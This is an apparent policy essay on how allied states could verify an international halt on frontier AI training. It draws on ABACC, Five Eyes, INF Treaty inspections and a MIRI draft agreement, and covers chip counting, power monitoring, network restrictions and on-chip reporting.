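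Several historians doubt that Argentina and Brazil were ever in a nuclear arms race that needed stopping. Spektor found plenty of suspicion and recrimination in the records, but no sign that either side feared a bomb enough to make the two countries nuclear rivals. Many of their scientists, he notes, had trained together in Europe and the United States and kept in touch. The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012) concluded more bluntly that the political rivalry never became a nuclear one. Goldemberg and colleagues found no historical evidence that either country had a nuclear weapons programme.

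The first two of these accounts are not independent, because Spektor and Nicholas Wheeler, a Birmingham professor, together ran the oral history behind the Birmingham conclusion. They interviewed the people who had negotiated the cooperation, and those people might well remember the rivalry as milder than it was. But Spektor also used documents from the time, and the Argentine government's behaviour supports his account.

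The best test is Cachimbo, a Brazilian air force base in the Amazon. Reports in 1986 claimed that the military was preparing a nuclear test site there, and the Brazilian government denied the facility's existence until 1990. Argentina knew about it and kept cooperating. Spektor argues that Argentina could be patient because it had little fear of Brazil's intentions. The Wilson Center's *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* gives a more dramatic account, in which Sarney and Alfonsín took a "leap of faith" during a series of crises. In both accounts, the presidents extended some trust before anyone could verify that it was justified.

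Some trust therefore came first, and inspection added to it, but the two countries never became able to do without inspectors. More than two decades after ABACC's founding, Spektor concluded that its structures had managed mutual suspicion without removing it. Some officials in Argentina opposed accepting wider IAEA powers because these might make ABACC redundant, and Argentina would then lose its one chance to "peep into" Brazil's programme. This is useful evidence for a halt among allies because it shows that a government can be on good terms with a neighbour for decades and still want to see inside its plants.

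The United States and its closest allies already trust each other far more than Argentina and Brazil did in 1980, so they could probably skip most of the preliminaries. They would need to, because Argentina and Brazil took five years and eight months to get from the first presidential declaration to the Guadalajara agreement, and a halt could not wait that long while algorithms kept improving.

It is harder to say what would make allies want inspection. Argentina and Brazil hoped that a common front would relieve outside pressure on their nuclear industries. Both were short of money, and their finance ministries had come to see the nuclear programmes as a drag on growth. Neither country had decided to build the weapon it gave up, but members of a halt coalition would be giving up something their companies badly want to build, so the temptation to cheat (G in the model) would be much greater.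 The two staff papers describe no anomaly that reached the Commission, so they don't show how ABACC would handle a serious one.

### Equal programmes and unequal allies

Argentina and Brazil were well matched in the technology they agreed to inspect. An undated ABACC table shows what each country had, including some plants still under construction.

| Type of facility | Argentina | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
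| Conversion and fuel fabrication | 9 | 2 |
| Uranium enrichment | 2 | 3 |
| Power reactors | 5 | 3 |
| Research reactors and similar units | 7 | 8 |
| Other, such as laboratories and stores | 28 | 10 |
| Total | 51 | 26 |

Argentina has twice as many sites as Brazil, but each country has every type. An Argentine enrichment specialist can therefore judge a Brazilian enrichment plant, and each side has secrets it wants the other to respect. But Goldemberg and colleagues rank Brazil's economy as the seventh largest in the world and Argentina's as the 27th. Reciprocal inspection can evidently last despite a large difference in economic size when the programmes are similar.

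Dunlap doubts that the model would work between Israel and Iran or between the two Koreas, because in each pair only one side has nuclear weapons. He thinks India and Pakistan, which both have them, might be better candidates despite their hostility, though he sees little will there to accept inspection. Peixoto was more optimistic and thought parts of the system could work even in the Middle East. None of these regions has tried it, so both views are speculative. But if Dunlap is right, having similar nuclear programmes may matter more than being friendly, which suggests the model would be harder to apply to a coalition of friendly countries with very different AI industries.

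The United States and Norway, for example, could have identical rights to inspect each other but gain very different things. Norwegian inspectors would see some of the most advanced AI development in the world, while American inspectors would see much less that was new to them. American companies would also bear most of the risk of leaks. Washington would need another reason to take part, most plausibly the chance to check whether advanced chips sold to its allies had stayed where the buyers said they were. Brazil, the larger economy, also accepted inspection for reasons beyond what it could learn from Argentina.

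Inspectors would also be hard to find. Many of the people who understand large training runs work for a handful of competing companies. If a French developer lent an engineer to inspect an American data centre, that engineer would be back at a rival firm a week later. Even Brazil, after years of cooperation, refused to let inspectors see its centrifuges at Resende because of the risk of industrial espionage. An AI coalition could instead recruit from universities and government laboratories, or bar inspectors from working for a competitor for a year or two afterwards. Either rule would shrink the supply of experts and lose some of the savings that make ABACC cheap.

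Smaller allies would feel this shortage most. They could pool their experts in a joint team to inspect the United States, while American inspectors visited each of them. The team would need shared training, a permanent office and someone to decide what its reports said, so the smaller members would end up building a common inspectorate.

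## The case for shared intelligence instead of inspectors: Five Eyes

Allies could have their intelligence agencies check compliance instead of building an inspectorate. The Five Eyes countries have pooled signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic emissions) since the 1940s, without a common court or any body that can overrule a government. If they watched each other's AI industries as closely as they watch foreign militaries, each could keep foreign inspectors out of its data centres and still learn whether its partners were training in secret.

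Sharing intelligence would suit Washington better than either nuclear model, Euratom or ABACC, because the United States would give up no powers. It would also help with the biggest weakness of those models, which is that their inspectors mostly visit places that governments have declared. An intelligence agency can look anywhere, and a cheating government never knows when it is safe. The agencies already have satellites, analysts and secure links, so they could start almost at once.

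Research on AI verification gives the idea some support. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list national intelligence as one of six largely independent ways to check compliance. They argue that any one of the six could work alone if states built it fully, and that intelligence, whistleblowers and staff interviews need the least preparation. But they also say it is unclear how effective these three would be, and they are considering agreements between rivals as well as friends.

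### What the partners agreed to share

Britain and the United States signed the agreement now called UKUSA on 5 March 1946 to continue their wartime codebreaking partnership. They agreed to keep it secret, and Newsday's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published* notes that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, did not officially acknowledge it until 2006.

The working rules are in *Appendix A to British-U.S. C.I. Agreement* (1946) and the appendices that follow it, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) declassified in 2010. Britain and the United States give each other their raw intercepts and finished intelligence without waiting for a request. Each also reports which codes it is working on and roughly how many people it has assigned to them, but neither has to reveal how it intercepted a message.

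Neither country gives the other orders. Each does the work that suits its own needs, and they compare their plans so they can remove "unwanted duplication". Some duplication would be useful during a halt, because two agencies that search the same region separately can catch each other's mistakes.

A 1956 redraft of the main agreement, in NSA's *UKUSA Agreement* (1955), covers six kinds of work, from intercepting messages to breaking codes and studying how foreign governments organise their communications. A country needs its partner's consent to withhold the product of this work. It may withhold a method without consent, but it must describe the method well enough to convey its significance. A halt coalition could adapt the rule on methods to sensitive data centres, so that a member could refuse to show one but would have to admit that it exists.

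Another appendix from the 1950s gives each country control over what happens to its intelligence. Neither Britain nor the United States may pass an item the other produced to Canada, Australia or New Zealand without the producer's consent, apart from agreed exceptions. This rule, known as originator control, makes sharing safer because a partner cannot spread a secret that might expose its source. It would also slow warnings during a halt. If American intercepts showed that a company was hiding chips, Britain could not tell Canada until the United States agreed.

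Consent to release intelligence would be harder to get as the coalition grew. If a warning combined material from five agencies, and each independently had a 90% chance of agreeing to release its part, all five would agree only about 59% of the time.

### Watching outsiders and watching each other

Five Eyes is a system for sharing intelligence about other countries. The 1946 appendices define communications intelligence as the study of messages that British and American officials did not send. The 1956 redraft covers "foreign" communications and excludes the United States and the whole Commonwealth from its definition of a foreign country. The agreement therefore requires Britain to tell Washington what it learns about Russia, but not what Britain itself is doing.

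Liaison officers are the closest thing the partnership has to inspectors. Under the redraft, they normally have unrestricted access to the parts of a partner's agencies that produce communications intelligence, except any parts that hold material the partners do not exchange. In the 1950s the Australian signals centre in Melbourne went further, with a joint staff from Britain, Australia and New Zealand. Liaison officers learn a great deal about how a partner watches others, but they would not see what its AI companies are training. They could even hinder an investigation, because British analysts who suspected a secret American programme would have to hide their work from the American officers in their own building.

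The partners also developed an understanding that they would not target each other's citizens. The limits of this understanding became public when Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked a draft NSA directive. Time reported that the draft was dated January 2005 and that the NSA would not say whether it became policy.

Extracts from the draft accompany the NSA's *SID Analysts Can Now Unminimize Incidentally Collected UK Contact Identifiers* (2007). According to the NSA, both governments had "reserved the right" to spy on each other's citizens unilaterally when their national interests required it. NSA staff could propose such targeting if telling the partner would harm American interests, or if the partner had already refused to cooperate. The agency's signals intelligence director would have to approve the proposal, and the results would be kept from all foreigners.

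The NSA marked the passages about acting alone as too sensitive for any foreign partner to see. But it let all four partners see a passage that allowed targeting a partner's people and communications with that partner's full knowledge and cooperation, if both countries would benefit. The 2007 memo records a milder form of cooperation, in which the NSA and Britain's liaison office agreed that American analysts could use British email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses they had picked up incidentally to trace who was in contact with whom. The analysts still needed separate authority to target British people for the content of their messages.

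A halt would require members to watch each other openly, which reverses the norm. Starting from the draft's passage on consent, each member could agree in writing that its partners may monitor its large data centres, power supplies and chip imports, but not its ministers, diplomats or private citizens. This is an inference from the draft, and no government has proposed it.

Consent would matter most when one ally discovered another's spying. Time noted that Snowden's revelations had already angered France and Germany. If French officials found American spies inside a Paris AI company without having agreed to such monitoring, the two governments would probably argue about the spying instead of the chips. Companies would also want protection for their trade secrets. The 1956 redraft bars passing communications intelligence to anyone who would exploit it commercially, unless the partner consents,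 and a halt agreement would need at least that much protection.

### What agencies could see from outside

Large hidden data centres are the easiest to find. They need transformers and a strong grid connection to power their chips, and rows of cooling equipment because the chips turn nearly all that electricity into heat. Satellites can photograph this equipment during construction, and infrared sensors may pick up the heat once the chips are running.

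The table below gives rough figures, based on the assumption that each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, and that an average American home uses 1.2 kilowatts.

| Hidden cluster (H100s) | Power | Equivalent in homes | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 1,200 | 3 weeks |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 12,000 | 2 days |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 120,000 | 6 hours |

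A state would struggle to hide the largest of these clusters from its allies. The smallest could fit in an ordinary warehouse without its power use looking odd. A government could put the middle one inside a factory. Some aluminium smelters use several hundred megawatts, so another 14 would barely be noticeable. Newer chips also do more work per watt, which makes a cluster of a given capacity easier to hide.

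Baker and colleagues consider satellite images less robust than their six main methods, so they treat the images as a supplement. Their study covers thousands of chips running for several months, so even their more optimistic conclusions do not apply to a thousand chips running for the three weeks it takes to break the ban.

A secret cluster is probably easier to detect through its chip purchases than through its heat. Somebody has to order the chips, pay for them and ship them, and intelligence agencies could intercept messages at each step. Allied governments can get much of this information legally from export licences and customs records. Intelligence would add most where a buyer used front companies or bought second-hand chips that their owners had reported as scrapped.

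All these methods are much better at finding a data centre than at showing what it is computing. A satellite would miss a switch from serving customers to forbidden training, just as Euratom's cameras would. Power use puts a ceiling on how much computing a site can have done. It can also help distinguish training from serving customers, because large training runs can make thousands of chips pause and restart together, whereas demand from users tends to rise and fall with the time of day. But an operator could smooth out the pattern with batteries or by giving idle chips pointless work.

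To learn more, an agency would have to hack the data centre or recruit someone who works there. Baker and colleagues think human sources and cyber operations could help with every part of verification, including at known sites, and a capable agency could probably use them this way. But between allies, these methods are a poor substitute for inspection. An inspector would see only what the parties had agreed to show, whereas a hacker might copy the company's models and weaken its security. Governments that rejected inspectors to protect commercial secrets would then be putting those secrets at greater risk.

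### How likely an insider is to talk

People who work on a secret programme can reveal both where it is and what it is training. Suppose the programme employs n people, and each independently has a probability q of telling a partner government. The probability that at least one does so is:

probability of a report = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If 50 people know the secret and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, there is a 64% chance that a partner will hear of it. If each has a 1% chance, 69 people must know the secret for the probability to exceed one half, the level needed to deter a state with as much to gain from cheating as to lose.

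Real insiders would not decide independently whether to talk. A government would choose people it trusted and tell them that the work was patriotic, so perhaps none would talk. This is why Baker and colleagues say that the method depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. The law is also an obstacle, because an American engineer who told British intelligence about a classified American programme could go to prison for espionage. Members would need to change their laws so that anyone could legally report a breach to a named official in a partner country.

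### What it means when nobody finds anything

Each member needs reassurance as well as warnings. When its intelligence agencies find no cheating, how reassuring that is depends on how likely they were to detect it. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that an ally is cheating. If its agencies would detect 60% of secret programmes and they find nothing, the chance falls to about 4%. If they would detect only 20%, it falls to about 8%, so the search is hardly worth the effort.

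Small members would have trouble telling which of these situations they were in. They would rely heavily on American satellites and intercepts, and the existing rules do not require the United States to explain how it collected the intelligence. The problem would be worse if the United States were the suspect. The other four could not use American agencies to investigate the American government, and they would have to keep their findings out of the shared channels. Pooled intelligence would therefore give the United States much better assurance of compliance than it would give its allies.

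Even a clear discovery might be hard to use without exposing its source. Under the 1946 appendices, protecting sources is the paramount concern in peacetime. In wartime, British and American forces were to send reconnaissance or use some other deception before acting on an intercept, wherever practicable, so that the enemy would not guess how they had found the target. A government that learned of a secret cluster from an intercept might share its conclusion but withhold the proof, and the accused ally could then deny it. An inspection would solve this problem, because inspectors would use the intercept to decide where to go and would gather evidence there that everyone could examine.

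### When partners stop sharing

Five Eyes has survived serious quarrels, but members have restricted what they share during them. In February 1985 New Zealand refused a visit by an American destroyer because the United States would not say whether the ship carried nuclear weapons. The United States cut back the intelligence it gave New Zealand in response. New Zealand stayed in the partnership and kept receiving some signals intelligence, but full cooperation took decades to return.

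Press reports in 2025 described narrower limits. In July the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, reportedly stopped American agencies from sharing information about the Russia–Ukraine peace negotiations with the other members. In November the press reported that, more than a month earlier, Britain had stopped sharing intelligence with the United States about suspected drug-smuggling boats in the Caribbean, because British officials thought American strikes on the boats were illegal. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, denied that report.

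The partnership continued in each case, which is encouraging. But New Zealand lost intelligence in a dispute over ships, and the 2025 limits, if the reports are right, applied to the subjects the partners disagreed about. In a halt, such disagreements would include whether a member was cheating and how the others should punish it. A member could stop sharing intelligence about chips when its partners most needed it, without breaking a treaty or turning away an inspector.

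### The chip-making countries outside the group

Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, is not in Five Eyes. Neither are the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea. Companies in these four countries hold many of the records a coalition would need to count chips.

Admitting them would be slow, judging by the agreement's history. According to the NSA, Canada joined in 1948, and Australia and New Zealand only in 1956, even though all three had worked with the founders during the war. The 1956 redraft also required Britain and the United States to consult each other before either dealt with an outsider on communications intelligence. Taiwan poses a further difficulty because most governments do not recognise it as a state and would hesitate to sign a treaty with it.

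A coalition could avoid most of this by separating trade records from secret intelligence. Chipmakers and customs officials already know who bought which chips, and governments could exchange that information under ordinary commercial confidentiality rules. The Dutch and the Taiwanese could then help track the chips without seeing American intercepts, while the Five Eyes agencies concentrated on the chips that went missing.

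## The case for inspecting allies as strictly as rivals

A halt coalition could inspect Britain or Canada exactly as it would inspect China. An ally's chips are as dangerous as a rival's, and if a secret American programme produced a superintelligence that nobody could control, Canadians would be no safer for being America's allies. Scher and colleagues start from this position, arguing that no one anywhere can be allowed to build superintelligence even once.

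Friendship could still justify lighter checks, but in the simple model of cheating, where the required detection rate is G/(G + L), it does so only if it reduces the gain from cheating (G) by a larger proportion than the loss from being caught (L). If alliance halves both, the required rate stays the same. If G and L start out equal and alliance cuts the gain by a quarter but the loss by half, because friends forgive, the required rate rises from 50% to 60%.

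A long halt also gives even trustworthy members many chances to cheat. If ten allies each had an independent 1% chance per year of starting a secret programme, there would be an 87% chance that at least one would start within 20 years.

### Checks that assume no trust

The United States and China would run MIRI's proposed agreement through an Executive Council. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes them as the council's members "initially and perhaps ultimately". They lead the world in AI, so a halt would fail if either stayed out, and neither would trust the other's word that it was complying.

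The draft therefore gives both countries direct access to the evidence. Any training run large enough to need approval would require written consent from an American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both on site. The coalition's technical body would have to pass everything it learned to both governments unfiltered. Members would promise not to hide anything from each other's satellites.

America's allies would get no special treatment. A British company that wanted to train a modest model would need a Chinese inspector's signature. A Dutch company could sell chipmaking machines to a Japanese one only if the Council agreed unanimously, even though both countries were members. Scher and colleagues worry that a country could join, build up its chip industry and then withdraw, and a country that is an ally today could do that as easily as a rival.

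The draft is less strict about suspected secret sites. Any member can request a challenge inspection, and the accused country must open the site within 24 hours of the Council's call. But the Council must approve the inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the MIRI group modelled these inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it, and the accused country has no vote. An allied coalition would do better to copy the convention's rule.

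To answer the objection that rivals would never cooperate this closely, MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to defensive alliances between former enemies. Athens and Sparta fought together against Persia. Britain and France fought together against Russia in the Crimea, 39 years after the Napoleonic Wars. Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan. In each case the threat was serious enough that the parties set aside old grievances. The essay concedes that superintelligence is not an external enemy in the way a hostile state is, and that such coalitions last only as long as the threat does.

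These alliances are good evidence that enemies can cooperate, but they offer little guidance on inspection. Churchill could tell from events at the front whether the Soviet Union was fighting Germany, whereas a member of a halt coalition could cheat while appearing to comply. Allies can also become enemies quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals within a few years of defeating Germany together, and China's Nationalists and Communists resumed their civil war. If a halt is meant to last for decades, countries that join as allies could easily become rivals before it ends.

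### One forum for allies and rivals

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would set standards for the most advanced AI and monitor compliance. He worries that democratic allies would be held back if they accepted monitoring that others ignored, and thinks that a single forum for all the main AI states, including rivals, could reduce this risk. The agency would promote safe development instead of halting it, so applying his argument to a halt is an inference.

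Belfield considers an agency of American allies without China more likely than one that includes it. He expects general antagonism, Chinese anger about chip export controls and Western fears of Chinese spying to hinder Chinese membership. The allies also already control the supply of advanced chips, so they could encourage countries to meet the agency's standards by refusing to sell chips to those that didn't.

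His worry about undercutting is even more serious for a halt. If only the allies stopped, Chinese companies could draw level within months, and each ally would then be more tempted to restart in secret. Including China would therefore also make the allies easier to trust. If China would not join at first, the allies could still write rules strict enough for a rival, to avoid renegotiating them later.

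### How enemies watched each other's missile plants

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspect each other without relying on trust when they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. The treaty banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each country could keep up to 30 resident inspectors at one of the other's missile plants for up to 13 years. The first teams arrived on 2 July 1988, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. The Americans went to Votkinsk, a closed city in the Urals, and the Soviet team went to Magna, Utah.

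The Votkinsk plant had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and still assembled the SS-25, a permitted missile with a similar first stage. American inspectors could watch the gates day and night and patrol the perimeter, but they could not enter the plant. They could weigh and measure any railcar large enough to hold a banned missile, then scan it to measure the missile inside. The scan could distinguish the two missiles by the second stage, which was 20 centimetres shorter on the SS-20 (2.87 metres, compared with 3.07 metres on the SS-25). Eight times a year, the inspectors could also choose a missile and look inside its canister.

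Inspectors could not reliably distinguish permitted inference from forbidden training by taking measurements at a data centre's gate. They could count the chips going in and out from outside, but checking what the chips were doing would probably require people or devices inside. Inspectors enforcing an AI halt would therefore need more access to an ally's data centre than American inspectors had to a Soviet missile plant.

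The INF Treaty also brought Soviet inspectors into the allied countries where American missiles were based. Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany all agreed to let them visit. A Soviet colonel cited by the Federation of American Scientists said Soviet teams checked 26 of the 31 sites in Western Europe and the United States in the first six weeks. A government that could admit Soviet officers to a missile base could presumably admit Canadian engineers to a data centre, although a data centre holds commercial secrets that a missile base does not.

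The inspections did not save the treaty. The United States later concluded that Russia had tested a banned missile, the 9M729. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018), the United States gave Russia the names of companies involved and the coordinates of the tests. Russia denied the violation, the United States withdrew, and the treaty ended in August 2019. The resident inspectors could not have caught the tests, because their 13-year inspection period ended in 2001 while the ban continued. A halt coalition should make inspection rights last as long as the halt.

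### What past treaties chose

Most of the evidence on inspection between rivals comes from pairs of states, but a halt coalition would be a group. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari compared bilateral and multilateral treaties using an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Bilateral treaties used the states' own inspectors 95% of the time and inspectors from an institution 4.9% of the time. Multilateral treaties used institutional inspectors 47.4% of the time.

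These percentages are consistent with 3 of 61 bilateral mechanisms and 18 of 38 multilateral ones having institutional inspectors. Such inspectors were therefore about ten times as common in multilateral mechanisms as in bilateral ones, but slightly more than half of the multilateral mechanisms had none.

The database also contains ten clauses that forbid interfering with another state's satellites and similar means of surveillance, and seven that forbid concealment. All 17 are in bilateral treaties, and the examples that Andersson Sundén and colleagues name are all between Washington and Moscow. The two rivals gave each other written permission to watch, which the Five Eyes partners never did, judging by their declassified agreements. Allies could borrow these clauses almost word for word.

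The analysis was done in a two-day research sprint in April 2026 and shows only an association between the type of treaty and the type of inspector. Because it records only which designs negotiators chose, it cannot show which ones caught cheats. It also sorts treaties by the number of parties rather than by how friendly the parties were, so it cannot settle whether allies need strict inspection.

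### How the number of inspections grows

The number of members could explain much of the difference. The 45 pairs among ten members understate the work, because each pair needs an inspection relationship in both directions. A group of n members therefore needs:

inspection relationships = n(n − 1)

If every state inspects every other, two states need only 2 inspection teams, but eight need 56, with each state hosting seven. Andersson Sundén and colleagues give this coordination problem as one reason for using a neutral body. They add that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

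The members could avoid most of this by sharing a pool of inspectors and leaving out nationals of whichever state they were inspecting. Eight members would need eight agreements with the pool. If each lent 25 inspectors, 175 would be available to inspect any one member. A country that used its 25 to inspect its seven partners separately would have only three or four for each. The pool would keep ABACC's principle that nobody checks their own country, but a government might have none of its citizens on some visits. That government could ask for a guaranteed place on teams visiting the partner that worried it most.

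MIRI's draft limits the number of inspection relationships by letting only two members send their own inspectors to all the others. With eight members, that would mean 14 relationships, and the other six members would have to rely on the technical body. This would be a poor rule for an alliance without China, because the United States would inspect everyone and no comparable power would inspect the United States. The EU could perhaps fill the second place as a bloc.

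### Inspections that nobody has to request

A strict coalition also needs a way to start inspections when members are reluctant to accuse a friend. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose automatic triggers, which would send inspectors whenever monitoring found an anomaly in a country's compute use. They argue that states have avoided requesting challenge inspections when the violator had a powerful patron, so an inspection should not depend on anyone's willingness to accuse.

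Their design would start with continuous monitoring. A global network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing, along with readings that operators shared voluntarily. Inspectors would then visit sites that showed anomalies or that a member asked about, and would routinely visit the most important facilities. The treaty data give this approach some support, since institutional inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states' own inspectors did.

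A trigger for a halt might work as follows, though the details are inferred. A data centre declares that it is serving customers, and meters record its power use and the traffic between its chips. The members agree in advance how far these readings may depart from the declaration. If the readings stay outside those limits for several hours, the inspectorate must investigate without a vote by any government.

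The main practical problem would be false alarms. Suppose the coalition tested 500 data centres every day, and each test had a one in a thousand chance of wrongly flagging a site. That would produce about 180 false alarms a year. MIRI's draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, so a few large members could soon reach their limits. The inspectorate could first ask the operator for records and visit only if they didn't explain the reading. If records resolved nine out of ten false alarms, about 18 unnecessary visits a year would remain.

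Triggers would do less to find secret sites, which have no meters reporting to the coalition.

### Whether strict rules would insult allies

Some allies would surely object to being treated like China. But inspection is less of an accusation when everyone has to accept it, as with Euratom's routine visits. Scher and colleagues point out that the United States keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant and that American slaughterhouses cannot operate without federal inspectors present. These rules apply to good and bad operators alike.

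Lenient rules for allies could eventually cause more offence than strict rules for everyone. A coalition with a lighter standard for trusted members would have to decide who qualified, and the countries left out would know that their partners trusted them less. If doubts later arose about a trusted member, moving it to the stricter standard would amount to a public accusation. If the rules were strict for everyone from the start, the coalition could look more closely at a member without changing its status.

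The United States accepted a similar bargain under the INF Treaty. It opened the Magna plant in Utah for reciprocity, although the plant had stopped making motors for banned missiles in 1987 and Soviet inspectors probably had little to discover there. Equal rules didn't end the arguments. Soviet officials at Votkinsk frequently raised the treatment of their inspectors in Utah, according to the Federation of American Scientists. But a dispute over equal treatment is easier to settle than one over whether an ally is cheating.

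Exceptions could spoil this advantage. MIRI's draft allows less physical access and more automated checks at sites that matter for national security, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that different procedures might make the agreement look unfair. A coalition could reduce this risk by giving every member the same exceptions.

Uniform rules would still not produce equal numbers of visits to each country. If inspections depended on how many chips a site held, most would take place in the United States, and an American president could describe the rule either as fair treatment or as foreigners singling out American companies. Strict inspection would probably make it harder for allies to cheat, but it would also give the United States more reason to stay out of the coalition.

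## How much access compute inspection needs, and whether allies would grant it

Allies might find inspection easier than rivals do because they would let each other see more. This could be a big advantage in AI, where many of the devices that would check a data centre without exposing its secrets are unfinished. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical inspections and other kinds of access can often make up for missing technology. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) concludes that states cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Allies who opened their data centres to each other might be able to start verifying such rules sooner.

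The companies that run the data centres would have to agree to inspections, or their governments would have to make them. Their most valuable secrets are model weights, the numbers that training produces, which anyone would need to run a copy of the model. They also guard their code and their customers' data. The table orders the checks by how close they bring an inspector to these secrets. The judgements about readiness draw on Scher and Thiergart (2024) and Baker and colleagues (2025). The last column is an inference.

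| Check | What it proves | Ready? | What an ally could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and sales records | Who should have each chip | Yes, but weak for chips already sold | The company's capacity and plans to expand |
| Counting and seals | The declared chips are there | Yes | Layout, cooling and network design |
| Cameras | The chips have stayed there | Yes | Staff and maintenance routines |
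| Power and network measurement | How hard the chips work and how much data they exchange | Partly | Customer demand and the timing of large jobs |
| Reports from the hardware | Where a chip is, or what it is running | Not securely enough | A rough location, or weights and code if a device leaks |
| Examining or re-running recorded work | Whether the work matches the declaration | Only if the company shows its records | Weights, code and customer data |

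### Checking that the chips are there

After comparing the sales and delivery records, inspectors visit to check whether the chips exist. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start such visits immediately.

Inspectors would need to open only a small random sample of servers. Suppose a data centre holds 100,000 chips in 12,500 servers, and its operator has replaced 1% of the servers with empty boxes. An inspector who opened 230 servers at random would have a 90% chance of finding at least one fake. But each server would have to stop working while the inspector looked inside, and the operator would want compensation.

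Seals are less useful on servers than in a nuclear store, because servers break and technicians have to open them. Electronic seals that record each opening would help. ABACC's *Annual Report 2004* describes electronic seals being used in a similar way at Embalse, an Argentine power station, in case one agency's inspector was unavailable. Cameras need to send a live signal so that inspectors learn of failures promptly. The same report says that one of the cameras at Atucha I, another Argentine plant, had failed, and ABACC found out only when inspectors visited.

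None of these checks reveals much more than a building contractor would know. An ally would probably allow them, and a rival might too, if it got the same in return.

### Why occasional visits are too slow

Even a perfect count of the chips doesn't show how they have been used since the last count. At half their full speed, 16 H100s would take four years to reach the ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP, but a data centre with 100,000 could reach it in about 5.6 hours if the work were divided perfectly among them. Real training doesn't divide that well, but the operator could use only a tenth of the chips and still finish in a little over two days.

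ABACC averaged about 1.6 inspections per facility in 2025, or one every 230 days. The visits are also short. According to ABACC's *Annual Report 2023* (2024), 108 inspections took 340 inspector-days, or about three each, apparently not counting preparation and reporting. The next table shows how large a cluster would have to be to complete a forbidden run between two visits.

| Time between visits | Largest cluster that could not finish in between |
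|---|---|
| 230 days | 100 chips |
| 1 month | 770 chips |
| 1 week | 3,300 chips |
| 1 day | 23,000 chips |

Nuclear inspectors can work more slowly than inspectors of an AI halt could. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, of plutonium in used fuel within three months, and of low-enriched or natural uranium within a year. It bases these goals on how long a state would need to turn each material into a weapon. By the same reasoning, inspectors of an AI halt would need to detect forbidden training at a large data centre within hours.

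A late inspection is also more useful at a nuclear plant than at a data center. Stolen plutonium is still missing when the inspectors arrive. After a forbidden training run, every chip is still in place and the only new thing is a file, which the operator can copy and hide.

Inspectors could use occasional visits to count chips, test the monitoring equipment and question staff. They could also catch an operator who was careless with records. But occasional visits cannot show that a large data centre obeyed the limit the rest of the time, so something has to record its activity continuously.

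### Measuring from outside the machines

A power meter is the simplest continuous monitor, but Scher and Thiergart expect that inspectors would find it difficult to tell training from other work by power use if a state were trying to deceive them. They think it could become feasible if the operator gave inspectors temporary access to its code. Inspectors could then run known jobs, record each job's power pattern, and look for those patterns later. An ally that granted this access for a few weeks would make a cheap power meter much more useful.

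Inspectors could also use compute accounting, which means adding up a data centre's declared and verified work and checking that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. The MIRI limit is so low that this is very hard at large sites. A site with 100,000 chips could reach it in 5.6 hours, or 0.06% of a year, so an error of just 1% in the inspectors' estimate of the site's total work could hide more than 15 forbidden runs. If the limit were a hundred times higher, one run would take 6% of the year, and the same error would hardly matter.

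Scher and Thiergart see more promise in restricting the network. A company could connect its chips in groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry the text that customers send and receive, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange in a big training run. They think building this would take only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would not have to see any code, but they would need physical access and continuing surveillance of the cables.

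A single group of 128 chips would need about six months to reach 10^24 FLOP, compared with 5.6 hours for the whole data centre, so a visit every three months would be useful again. One group could still pass the 10^22 approval limit in under two days, and developers keep getting better at training across chips with slow connections. But limiting the connections between groups looks like the best first request to make of an ally, because it would restrict training a great deal while revealing very little, and companies would have few legal uses for a huge fast network during a halt anyway.

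### Reports from inside the machines

A chip can show roughly where it is by answering signals from servers at known locations. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can't be more than 200 kilometres away. The chip signs its answer with a secret key. If someone extracted the key, another machine could answer for the chip while the chip was elsewhere, and Scher and Thiergart think chips need better protection against this.

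Reports on what a chip is running would be far more informative. Baker and colleagues say that security features built into the chip could offer the greatest transparency of their six methods, but that these features face unsolved technical problems and might come from an untrustworthy supplier. For a coalition of allies, that supplier would usually be American, so Canada and Japan would be relying on American chips to check whether American companies were complying.

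A separate device beside the chip could reduce this dependence, because the members could design and inspect it together. One family of designs, FlexHEG, puts a secure processor next to each AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it connects to, and the device's enclosure could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that one version would take less than two years to design and test, and that companies could then fit it to existing chips. The device would handle a company's most sensitive data, so the company would have to trust that it leaked nothing.

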